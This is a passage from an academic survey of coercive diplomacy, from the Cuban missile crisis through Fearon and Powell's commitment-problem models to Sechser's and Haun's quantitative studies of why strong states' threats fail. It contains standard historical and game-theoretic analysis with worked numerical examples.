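In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He assembled an invasion force in the southern states. George and Simons stress that he made the threat first and held back concessions until Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had seen that he was serious. He also limited his demand to the missiles and did not ask for the end of Fidel Castro's government or of the Soviet alliance with Cuba.

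Khrushchev wrote privately on 26 October that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the need for Soviet military specialists there would disappear. The next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well, since they could reach Soviet territory. The same day a Soviet missile in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy's military advisers urged him to attack.

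On 27 October Kennedy replied to Khrushchev's first message. If the Soviet Union removed the weapons under United Nations supervision and promised to bring in no more, the United States would end the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba". This was a clear case of coercive assurance, since the threatened punishment was an invasion. It also let Khrushchev say he had achieved his purpose, because he had always claimed that the missiles were there to defend Cuba and could now withdraw them as no longer needed.

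That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said the Americans needed a commitment by the next day. He also said the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, but the president could say nothing publicly about them because NATO had formally decided to place them in Turkey. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

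George and Simons also say Khrushchev was alarmed because he had given Soviet commanders in Cuba advance authority to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. But Soviet documents that appeared later indicate that Moscow drafted such an order without sending it, and that on 27 October it forbade any nuclear use without its approval. The danger was real in either case, because nobody in Washington knew that these weapons were in Cuba with their warheads.

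Neither promise became a binding agreement. Kennedy had made the pledge not to invade conditional on inspection, but Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft counted the departing missiles instead. When Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, he said there would be peace in the Caribbean if Cuba stayed free of offensive weapons and did not export revolution. Soviet and American negotiators failed to agree on a formal text, and in January 1963 they told the United Nations that the matter could rest. The pledge covered only invasion, and American sabotage operations against Cuba resumed that year.

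The promise about Turkey left even fewer traces. Khrushchev tried to confirm it in a letter, which Dobrynin handed to Robert Kennedy. Kennedy returned it, saying he could not risk such a document becoming public. Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner needed something incriminating to make a promise reliable, and Kennedy refused to create it. Even so, the Soviet leaders could have embarrassed the president before his allies by revealing the bargain, and he knew that. The United States removed the last Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963.

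Khrushchev also faced a further demand after he had agreed to remove the missiles, when Kennedy insisted that "offensive weapons" included the Il-28 bombers that the Soviet Union had sent to Cuba. Khrushchev protested, then gave way on 20 November. The phrase was vague enough to stretch, a danger that George and Simons's condition about precise terms should prevent. Khrushchev could risk misjudging the terms because the Soviet Union still had nuclear forces after it complied. Japan had no such protection against a broader reading of the terms once it had disarmed.

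The secrecy distorted the study of coercion, and possibly policy. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), obscured how explicit the promise had been. Theodore Sorensen, the presidential adviser who edited it, admitted this only in 1989. Fewer than ten of President Kennedy's advisers knew of the promise at the time, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. When Johnson became president and tried to coerce Hanoi, he and most of his officials knew an account of the Cuban crisis that credited the outcome almost entirely to firmness. It would be an overstatement to say that this caused the bombing of North Vietnam, but hiding half of the bargain made it easier to believe the lesson about national resolve that George and colleagues complained of.

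### Art and Cronin's count

In *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), Robert Art and Patrick Cronin extended George's approach to the years after the Cold War. Their contributors examined American coercive diplomacy in Somalia, Haiti, North Korea, Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and the Taiwan Strait, along with three responses to terrorism. Several of these disputes involved more than one attempt, which Art counted separately. He concluded that the United States had succeeded in roughly a third of its attempts.

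The figure depends on what counts as a success. Art required the target to comply after threats or a limited use of force. If the coercer had to wage war, Art counted the attempt as a failure even if the target then complied. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 before Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces from Kosovo. Because Milošević gave in without an invasion, this was successful compellence by Schelling's definition but failed coercive diplomacy by Art's. Haiti in 1994 narrowly meets Art's definition, because its military rulers agreed to leave only after they heard that American paratroopers were in the air.

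Art found that coercion is more likely to succeed when the coercer offers inducements, especially after it has made its threat credible. Kennedy followed that order in Cuba, and the finding gives some support to Hull's advice in 1945 to wait before making concessions. Art also advised governments not to attempt coercion unless they were ready to go to war or had prepared a way to back out.

Case studies can show how a promise worked in a particular crisis, but they have trouble showing that it was necessary. George and Simons had seven cases, two of them clear successes, and their summary table lists nine conditions. Any condition present in both successes looks necessary. But if all nine were irrelevant and each was present in half of all crises, each would have a one in four chance of appearing in both successes, and on average more than two of the nine would do so by luck.

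Some conditions are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. An analyst may conclude, just because an opponent gave in, that it thought the coercer more determined. George warned against such circular explanations and asked for evidence of how each side actually decided, but little was available for Saddam's Iraq or Hanoi in 1965. He and Simons were therefore cautious, saying that their research did not allow them to call even the three beliefs strictly necessary or sufficient, and that few factors, if any, were absolutely necessary to a given outcome.

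The choice of cases is also a problem. All seven of George and Simons's cases, and all of Art and Cronin's, involve the United States, usually against a much weaker opponent. Scholars also tend to select crises serious enough to leave a large record. They probably miss cases in which the target complied before the dispute became famous, and cases in which a government considered a threat but dropped it because it expected the target not to believe its promises. If assurance matters as much as Schelling thought, some of its most important effects would be in those missing cases.

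## Why a promise to stop may not bind: the commitment problem (1995–2017)

Kecskemeti and George explained why particular governments gave in or held out. In the 1990s political scientists used game theory to ask more generally why two governments that understand their situation would fight when they could settle. One of their two main answers was that a government may be unable to rely on a promise that the other side would later gain by breaking.

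### Why war needs an explanation

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war is costly for both sides. He imagined two people who have to divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each person between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting, because together they save the $40 a fight would cost.

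The same reasoning applies to unequal opponents. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost them *a* and *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, and both prefer peace if A's share of the prize lies between

**p − a and p + b**

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so it exists whenever war costs anything. If A grows stronger, it can insist on a larger share, but B would rather concede that share than fight, so A's added strength gives neither side a reason to go to war.

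Fearon assumed that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, that each side has one true chance of winning even if the two sides estimate it differently, and that the prize can be divided. The last assumption looks the weakest, because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon replied that governments can usually offer money or concessions on other issues to make up the difference. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them.

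If a settlement that both sides prefer to war nearly always exists, a government's expected gain from war does little to explain why it fought, and neither does the lack of a world authority to stop it. The government could have gained more by settling. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from reaching or keeping a settlement.

### What each side hides and what it can't promise

Fearon's first explanation is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, but they could not correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians would have dismissed any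 claim of Japanese strength as a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Russia therefore refused to compromise.

The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, however, neither can convince the other that he will keep the peace.

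More candour can resolve the first difficulty but not the second, because in Fearon's commitment problems the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. Before 1914, Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and so endanger the empire's internal stability. Russia might have liked to promise moderation to avoid being attacked while it was still weak. But once Russia had grown stronger, it would have been drawn to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In his account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

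A target can therefore doubt a coercer's promise for two reasons. It may not know how much the coercer wants, or it may know that any government in the coercer's position would come back for more. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that scholars had studied the first kind of doubt at the expense of the second, and that this distorts the history of the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought that taking the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia might be only a first step in German expansion eastwards, but he would not assume so. By August 1939 Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, could see no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted land in the east. Britain went to war as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. In the standard models of hidden information, however, a government that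 fully understood its opponent would always offer him enough to avoid war.

### When the thing demanded is a source of power

Money and prestige have little immediate effect on who would win the next war, while border fortresses, mountain passes and weapons have a large one. A target that gives up such military assets loses some of its ability to refuse the next demand, so Schelling's second mile becomes a problem of power as well as trust.

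Fearon's example is Finland in 1939. Among other demands, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad in a European war. He offered a larger stretch of Soviet forest in exchange for the land he wanted. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use his new position to demand more. They fought the Winter War, lost more territory than Stalin had first asked for, and kept their independence. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have led or contributed to the war. When the Finns refused, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had just agreed to let Soviet troops use bases on their soil, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. The annexations make the Finnish fear look reasonable, though they came after the refusal.

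An example shows why such a target refuses even a good offer. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the target now holds all of it. War would cost each side 0.1, and the coercer would win with probability 0.3. War is therefore worth 0.2 to the coercer (0.3 − 0.1) and 0.6 to the target (0.7 − 0.1). The coercer now has nothing, so the target has reason to believe the threat of war. The bargaining range gives the coercer between 0.2 and 0.4. Both sides would therefore be better off with a division of 0.25 for the coercer and 0.75 for the target than with war.

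The coercer now also demands the target's main weapon and promises to take no more than its 0.25 once it has the weapon. With the weapon, the coercer would win a war with probability 0.95.

| | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| What war is worth to the coercer | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| What war is worth to the target | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| Most the coercer can demand | 0.4 | everything |

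After the handover, the target would expect a payoff below zero from fighting, so it would give up the whole prize instead. The coercer can therefore break its promise and take all of it, worth 1, instead of the 0.25 it agreed to. The target foresees this and refuses to disarm, even though both sides may know that the deal would leave them better off than war. If war follows, the coercer gets 0.2 instead of the deal's 0.25, and the target gets 0.6 instead of 0.75.

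In the formula from the first section, *k* is 0 here, because the coercer will not attack after compliance. Refusal means certain war, in which the target loses 0.4 on average, so it would comply if that meant giving up only 0.25. But by complying it would lose the whole prize, because after the first concession it could not resist the others. A target that thought the coercer might keep its word out of honesty would need to be at least 80 per cent sure of this for the promised 0.75 to be worth the 0.6 it could expect from fighting.

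Powell generalized this reasoning. A party that is about to grow stronger can't credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting once it is strong, because it would then fight. In the example, the coercer could get 0.85 by war after the handover, so it can credibly leave the target no more than 0.15, which is less than the 0.6 the target can get by fighting now. Bargaining breaks down when the gain in power is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding war. Here the handover raises the coercer's value for war by 0.65, while avoiding war saves the two sides 0.2.

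According to Powell, all three of Fearon's commitment problems arise because large and rapid shifts of power prevent a better bargain. A government may attack to forestall a rival's growth, to strike first where doing so brings a large advantage, or to avoid conceding something that would strengthen its opponent. An opponent that will grow stronger gradually has time to make a series of concessions in return for peace, while surrendering a decisive weapon shifts most of the power at once.

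### Keeping some leverage, or giving some back

The most direct way to make such promises binding is for the target to keep enough strength to punish a breach. The division in the example would be self-enforcing if the handover raised the coercer's chance of winning from 0.3 to no more than 0.35, since war would then be worth no more to the coercer than the 0.25 it already had. If the coercer offered a better division, the target could accept a rise to 0.5. A target can therefore safely give up something, but the leverage that protects it is often what the coercer wants removed. This solution is impossible if the coercer demands complete disarmament.

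Some leverage may survive even complete defeat. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, noted that Kecskemeti's defeated governments could still bargain after losing their forces, and attributed this to small actions a loser can take that the winner would rather tolerate than reverse. The 0.15 in the example is leverage of this kind, and it disappears if ruling the target is no burden to the coercer.

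The coercer could also restore the balance by giving up some of its strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This reduced their incentive to attack it. Similarly, a coercer that receives the target's main weapon could scrap one of its own to keep the odds near 0.3.

In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) argues that a government trying to make a commitment credible by reducing its own choices must make a sacrifice that is visible and hard to undo. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, can no longer retreat. To make a promise of restraint credible in this way, a government would have to destroy its means of attack. Few governments powerful enough to demand another's disarmament would want to do that, and one that made the demand in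 order to become dominant would defeat its own purpose by giving up those means.

### Small steps

Fearon's 1996 paper models what happens when each of Schelling's instalments is a source of power. In each period, one state takes a piece of territory, and the other must accept the loss or fight. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Fearon proved that the second state never fights, even though each concession makes the next more likely, provided that the first state can take pieces as small as it likes and that a small change in territory changes the odds only slightly.

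Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that a state loses as much by fighting as it would gain from holding all the territory for one year, and that both states value next year at 90 per cent of this year. One state then takes 1 per cent of the total territory from the other every year. If the other state began with 70 per cent, it would disappear after 70 years. If territory did not affect the odds of winning, the first state would take 10 per cent at once and stop.

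At every step, the shrinking state is exactly as well off as if it had fought, because its worst losses are far in the future and count for little today. Small steps prevent the war, but the coercer gets all of what both sides save by avoiding it, and the shrinking state may still lose everything.

Whether the demands stop depends on how steeply power rises with possessions. If extra land makes little difference between roughly equal opponents, the weaker side grows less willing to concede as it loses land, and the two settle on a stable division. If a small gain sharply changes the odds of winning a war, each concession makes the weaker side easier to coerce, and it eventually loses all or nearly all of its land. Fearon showed that this pattern does not depend much on who makes the offers, so long as either side can fight instead of accepting one.

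Slicing fails when the steps can't be made small. Fearon imagines two countries separated by a river, where losing one's own bank lets the enemy advance rapidly on the capital. A state may fight rather than concede its bank, since the other side cannot commit not to exploit the crossing. Weapons may have similar thresholds. A government might still be able to deter an attack after giving up half its warheads, but not after giving up a few more.

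In Fearon's version, even a small jump in power can lead to war if one side already prefers war to the existing division and both care enough about the future. Powell showed that this depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of later benefits. If war instead permanently destroys a fixed fraction of those benefits, only a large jump makes war certain. If that fraction is a fifth, the chance of winning would have to shift by at least 25 percentage points. Most rivers and ridges would not shift it that much, but the handover in the example, which shifts it by 65 points, would.

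### Someone to enforce the bargain

Fearon's gunslingers have no sheriff to enforce an agreement between them. Powell compares their problem to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if each has roughly the same chance of winning either way, but only if the loser can't then go to court.

He uses the comparison to reject indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war. Two states that want the same indivisible territory could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the lottery could still attack. On this argument, even a dispute over a throne or a holy place is a commitment problem.

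An outside enforcer would have to be strong enough to defeat the coercer after the target had disarmed, and willing to accept the losses. When the coercer is already the strongest state, no such enforcer exists. When one does exist, the target has to trust it instead, and it faces the same temptations as the coercer. Fearon mentions that Thomas Hobbes and John Locke disagreed about this in the seventeenth century. Hobbes thought that only an enormous inequality of power could secure peace, and wanted an all-powerful sovereign. Locke thought great inequality was close to a state of war, because the weaker party could not know what the stronger party intended to do to it.

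A coercing government may delegate a decision to someone at home who is less tempted to break the commitment, as when a president tells a foreign opponent that only Congress can change a policy. Slantchev warns that a leader used to totalitarian government may not believe that a president is constrained. The legislature can also change its mind. Delegation helps most between governments that understand each other's institutions, but such governments seldom threaten each other with war.

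### Future dealings as collateral

Schelling's other remedy, the expectation of dealing with each other again, is weaker here because a disarmed target can no longer punish a breach. Fearon says that repeated dealings cannot make his gunslingers cooperate, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead. The usual strategy of cooperating until the other side stops, then retaliating, requires the injured party to survive with the power to retaliate.

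The collateral has to come from the coercer's relations with others, such as trading partners or other targets that are watching. In the example, the coercer gains 0.75 by taking everything after the handover, so it will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 0.75 in those relations by breaking it. A government that expects to make many more demands has the strongest reason to protect its record, but those future demands are also a reason to fear it. A coercer that has no future targets, or that will be too strong to need anyone's trust, has nothing at stake.

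Patience doesn't reliably help. It gives a party more reason to protect its reputation, but it also gives the target more reason to refuse a concession whose effects will last. In Fearon's model with fixed steps, a sufficiently patient state fights rather than make even the smallest concession to an opponent that is ready for war. Fearon later pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states bargain over the terms of a deal before they have to enforce it. If the deal will last a long time, they are less tempted to break it but have more reason to hold out for better terms.

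### When a coercer needs to reassure

Not every threat needs an elaborate promise. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus (2017) model when each is useful. They conclude that threats are useful in many kinds of disputes, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a state that convinces its opponent it will fight can secure a better settlement within that range. Assurances are needed only where war would break out without them.

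They identify two such situations. In one, power is shifting, as in the handover example. In the other, the parties value compromise so little that getting half of what they want is worth much less to them than half the value of getting all of it. There may then be no division that gives both as much as they expect from war. An assurance can help by lowering the smallest share the coercer would accept instead of fighting.

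In Cebul and colleagues' model, a leader who publicly promises not to attack, and then attacks, faces a political penalty at home. This makes war less attractive to that leader, so a smaller share is enough to keep the peace. In the handover example, the penalty would have to be at least 0.6 to make a war worth 0.85 no better than the promised 0.25. That is more than half the value of the prize, and only a leader who has something to fear from the public would face it.

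Cebul and colleagues doubt that domestic political costs are the right foundation for assurance in general. They cite research questioning whether these costs make threats much more credible, and regard them as at best an indirect link between assurance and success. They also cite contrary evidence that leaders lose support when they enter a conflict after promising to stay out. The model therefore describes a real constraint on some governments, but it leaves open what an autocrat could offer.

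The article also covers false assurances, including Hitler's in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. He declared publicly that the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia were his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to give up the borderlands, which contained the country's main fortifications, and in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Both kinds of doubt were present, because Hitler was lying about what he wanted and the loss of the fortifications would have exposed Czechoslovakia to any German government that later wanted more.

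### Is assurance automatic?

A simple argument holds that a threat automatically carries a believable promise not to punish after compliance, so a coercer should concentrate on making the threat believable. Punishment is expensive and achieves nothing once the target has complied. Slantchev observes that a threat has to be carried out, at some loss to its maker, when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds, but he has in mind promises of rewards, such as economic aid. A promise not to attack is easier to keep, because the coercer only has to do nothing, while breaking it means paying for a war.

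The argument holds in more cases than the commitment problem might suggest. If the coercer in the example had asked for a quarter of the prize in money and left the target its weapon, the coercer's chance of winning a war would still be 0.3. A war would then be worth 0.2 to the coercer, less than the 0.25 it already had. It would have no reason to attack, and the target would know that the coercer would not carry out a threat to attack unless paid more. The promise would be credible even from a coercer with no scruples. Whether the target can rely on the same division therefore depends on whether it has to disarm to get it.

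The argument also fits nuclear deterrence between the superpowers. Compliance meant leaving things as they were, so it gave the other side no new power, and any punishment risked devastating retaliation.

The promise not to punish fails if compliance makes punishment less dangerous for the coercer. A disarmed target cannot do much harm to an attacker, so disarming reduces the danger that was supposed to restrain the coercer. The promise also fails if the coercer wants to make an example of the target or wants something else that punishment would bring, such as the removal of the target's government. Schelling's small game assumed such a motive.

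Even when punishing a state that has complied would hurt the coercer and achieve nothing, the coercer may still make further demands. In 1939, even if the Finns did not expect Stalin to bomb Helsinki after they gave him the islands, they had to consider which later demands they would be able to refuse.

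## Counting threats: Sechser's data and the failures of strong states (2010–2018)

If the models of the commitment problem describe real governments, strong states should often fail to coerce weak ones, because a weak target can do little to hold a strong coercer to its promise. The case studies were too few to test this. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, collected 210 threats and found that coercers succeeded less often when their military budgets were larger than their targets' than when they were smaller. He thought targets resisted strong coercers partly because they feared further demands.

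### What Sechser counted

The Militarized Compellent Threats dataset covers the years from the end of the First World War to 2001. Sechser built it because most quantitative scholars were using lists of disputes and crises, many of which involved no demand. One such list contains 1,881 militarised disputes, including airspace violations and shots exchanged by border guards, and only 124 of them match an episode in his dataset.

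An episode qualifies if one state explicitly demands that another change the situation on the ground and threatens military force if it refuses. The threat can be verbal or consist of conspicuous troop movements that accompany the demand. Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin in 1962 counts because the Soviet leaders believed he spoke for the president. Each target counts as a separate episode, so the Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 appears twice. Several demands backed by one threat count as a single episode, but a coercer that makes a new threat with each new demand appears several times, as Britain and France do in their disputes with Germany over reparations. Schelling's second mile, if demanded with a new threat, would therefore be a new episode.

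Sechser left out threats between states already at war, so the Potsdam Declaration is not in the data. He also left out threats against rebels and terrorists, and implicit demands, which a target might refuse simply because it misunderstood them. He excluded faits accomplis, such as the flag-planting on the islet that Greece and Turkey both claim. An earlier dataset had treated the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a Soviet compellent threat, but Sechser pointed out that Moscow had demanded nothing and had hoped to finish the sites before the Americans noticed.

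Sechser kept bluffs in his data, along with threats by governments that meant to attack whatever the target did. Historians can often identify these cases afterwards, but the target had to decide without knowing whether it faced one.

Sechser coded each target as complying fully, partly or not at all, and counted only full compliance as success. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41.4 per cent. A separate variable records whether the coercer later took what it wanted by force, so the American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait counts as a failed threat followed by successful brute force.

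Paul Huth estimated that deterrent threats made in a crisis to protect another country succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Vesna Danilovic, who studied great powers, put the rate at 50 per cent. Sechser considers the comparison with his own figure for compellent threats tentative, because governments issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

### Power and failure

Sechser compared the success rates of different groups of coercers.

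| Coercers | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger military budget than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Smaller military budget than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Visible show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Democracies | 65 | 40.0% |
| Other governments | 145 | 42.1% |

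The gap between coercers with larger and smaller budgets is 23 percentage points. If military spending made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. But the comparison doesn't adjust for what the coercers demanded or from whom. Sechser offers it as a first test of plausibility and says it cannot replace a fuller statistical model.

The figures for shows of force are a reason not to attribute every outcome to assurance. Coercers that moved troops or ships succeeded four times as often as those that did not. Mobilising may have made the threat more believable, or governments may have mobilised mainly when they were already determined to fight. Democracies and other governments succeeded at nearly equal rates, which does not support the idea that leaders who answer to voters are more successful coercers.

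### Fighting to look tough

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, had already proposed an explanation for the failures of strong states. A target that gives in shows that threats work on it, which may invite new demands. It therefore loses more by complying than the thing the coercer asked for, and Sechser calls this additional loss a reputation cost. A coercer can compensate the target by demanding less or by offering a side payment, and if the compensation is large enough, even a target that cares about its reputation will comply. Threats therefore fail when the coercer underestimates the reputation cost, not because of reputation alone. Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely and also increases the reputation cost itself.

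In his 2018 chapter *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser presents a related model in which a target holds a prize worth 1. The coercer demands a share, and the target either hands it over or fights a war in which the winner takes everything. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would cost the coercer 0.05. War would cost a tough target 0.05 and a weak target 0.15, but the coercer cannot tell which type it faces.

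A tough target expects 0.45 from war, so it will accept any demand up to 0.55, while a weak one expects 0.35 and will accept up to 0.65. The coercer can demand 0.55 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.65 and risk a war. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the target is tough, the larger demand yields 0.59 on average, which is more than the certain 0.55, so the coercer takes the risk. It would do so whenever the chance of a tough target was below one half.

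Now suppose there will be a second dispute, which counts half as much as the first. A weak target that accepts a demand for 0.65 reveals its weakness and faces the same demand again, so it gets 0.525 over the two disputes. If it refuses and fights, it gets 0.35 from the first dispute, but the coercer then takes it for a tough target and demands only 0.55 in the second. Its total is 0.575, so it fights to look tough.

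To avoid this, the coercer has to reduce its first demand to 0.60, which gives a weak target exactly 0.575 for complying. The 0.05 reduction compensates the target for the reputation it loses by complying. If the coercer underestimates how much the target cares about the second dispute and demands 0.63, even a weak target will refuse. *Goliath's Curse* attributes this kind of error to strong coercers.

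Sechser concludes that coercers who can credibly promise to make no further demands are likely to succeed more often, but his equations support this only if the coercer misjudges the target's fear of further demands. A well-informed coercer allows for that fear by asking for less, so it risks refusal by a tough target whenever the chance of facing one is below one half, with or without a second dispute. A believable promise would let it obtain 0.65 instead of 0.60 from a weak target, but its threats would fail just as often.

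The chapter also offers a different explanation of why strong states fail. War costs a stronger coercer less and its target more. Suppose the coercer's cost falls to 0.02, while the costs of a tough and a weak target rise to 0.06 and 0.18. The coercer will then make the larger demand as long as the chance of meeting a tough target is below 60 per cent, instead of 50. If all values of that chance are equally likely, its threats fail 18 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent. The stronger coercer fails more often because it is willing to risk the larger demand more often, but it still gains more on average. This explanation does not require anyone to doubt a promise, since it applies equally to a single dispute with no second demand to fear.

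Sechser uses Finland in 1939 as an example in both works. Stalin's negotiators spent months trying to find out how much the Finns would concede. At one point they pointed to places on a map and asked whether the Finns might give up this island. The Finns saw the purpose of the question and did not cooperate. Stalin moderated his demands several times but did not believe that so small a country would resist him. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war.

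Fearon used the same crisis to illustrate a different fear, that ceding the islands would weaken Finland's defences and make the next Soviet demand harder to resist. A country can fear for both its reputation and its defences, and the Finnish case cannot show which fear mattered more.

### Signs of demands to come

If targets resist because they expect further demands, they should give in more readily to a coercer that is unlikely to make more. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this on more than 200 threats. No dataset records what each target expected, so he looked for circumstances that would have given it reason to expect more demands, including the coercer's proximity, past aggression and ability to send forces abroad. Targets were more willing to give in when they had less reason to expect future challenges, which supported his argument.

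This is better evidence that restraint matters than the comparison of military budgets is. A nearby coercer with a record of aggression and forces it can send abroad should also be better able to carry out its present threat. If targets cared only about that threat, these features should have made them more compliant.

The evidence remains indirect, however. Neighbours often demand land, and a target may defend land more stubbornly than a policy, whoever makes the demand. A country that has suffered aggression may also resist out of hatred.

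### Coercers with nuclear weapons

In Sechser's data, nuclear states made only six successful threats against states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made two, against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The United States made the other four, against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks only the threat to France could plausibly have involved the possible use of nuclear weapons.

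In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states' compellent threats were no more likely to succeed than other states', even after accounting for the fact that governments choose when to make threats. They argued that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing disputed land, and that if a coercer used them to punish a target, the condemnation and other consequences would be too severe for the threat to be believable. Nuclear threats are more believable in deterrence, because a government might accept those consequences to defend its own survival.

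On this account, the threat itself is weak, and better assurances would not fix that. The 18 per cent in the table is based on only 33 cases, so it does not show that acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state a worse coercer. If four of the 27 failures had been successes, the difference from other coercers would no longer be statistically significant at the usual level. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) concluded, from a broader set of crises, that states with nuclear superiority tend to win more often. Sechser admits that the two findings appear inconsistent.

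### Haun's objection

In *On Death Ground* (2010), Haun argued that strong states fail mainly because they ask for too much. A great power that would almost certainly win a war can make very large demands, but a government will resist a demand that threatens its survival if it can, however reliable the coercer's promises are. Haun accepted that commitment problems exist, but thought great powers could usually overcome them by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations, exchanging concessions step by step, or making it less humiliating for the target's leader to give in.

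He tested the two explanations on 77 compellent disputes between great powers and weaker states from 1918 to 2003. His survival rule predicted that a target would refuse if compliance threatened the state's control of its people, its homeland, its government or its economy, and comply otherwise. He made an exception for nine targets with no means of resisting, such as Austria in 1938 and the Baltic states in 1939. He predicted that these would comply, and all nine did.

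His commitment rule predicted that the target would refuse when the great power had deployed more forces than its current demand required, because it could use those forces to back further demands. The rule made no prediction for ten cases in which compliance would have ended the target's existence, since a government that would not survive could not benefit from a promise about the future.

The survival rule correctly predicted the outcome in 51 of 77 cases (66 per cent), and the commitment rule did so in 29 of 67 (43 per cent). When Haun controlled for other influences in a statistical model, the additional forces were associated with greater success for the great power, the opposite of what the commitment rule predicted.

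These results are less damaging to Sechser than they look. Forces beyond those the demand required would make a target worry about the next demand, which is what Haun meant to measure, but they also raise *d*, the chance of punishment for defiance. In his statistical model, Haun also counted the great power as successful if it achieved its aim by invasion, which additional forces make easier. He included a variable for coercers that switched to brute force, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

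The survival rule's score also overstates its predictive power. Since 43 of the 77 targets gave in, always predicting compliance would have been right in 56 per cent of cases. Without the exception for helpless targets, Haun's rule would have been right in 55 per cent. The exception is reasonable, but a scholar who already knows that Finland fought and Estonia did not may find it easier to decide which of them had the means to resist. By Haun's coding, at least 19 of the 34 failures involved demands that did not threaten the target's survival.

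One of those failures was Poland in 1939. Germany demanded the city of Danzig and a route across Polish territory. The survival rule predicted that Poland would comply, but Poland refused, as the commitment rule predicted. Hitler had broken his assurance about Czechoslovakia only that March. Germany's demand was limited on its own, but it threatened Poland's survival if more demands were likely to follow. A scholar who codes the size of a demand but not what the target expected next will miss that difference.

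The two accounts are hardest to separate when a coercer demands that a state give up its means of self-defence, because the demand is large in itself, as Haun emphasises, and also creates a commitment problem.

### Why the success rates differ

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book on coercive assurance, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, "depending on how one counts". Pauly puts the rate for stronger coercers in general at 36 per cent, which matches Sechser's figure for coercers with larger military budgets. But Haun writes that great powers have succeeded in "just over half" of their attempts to coerce weak states since the First World War.

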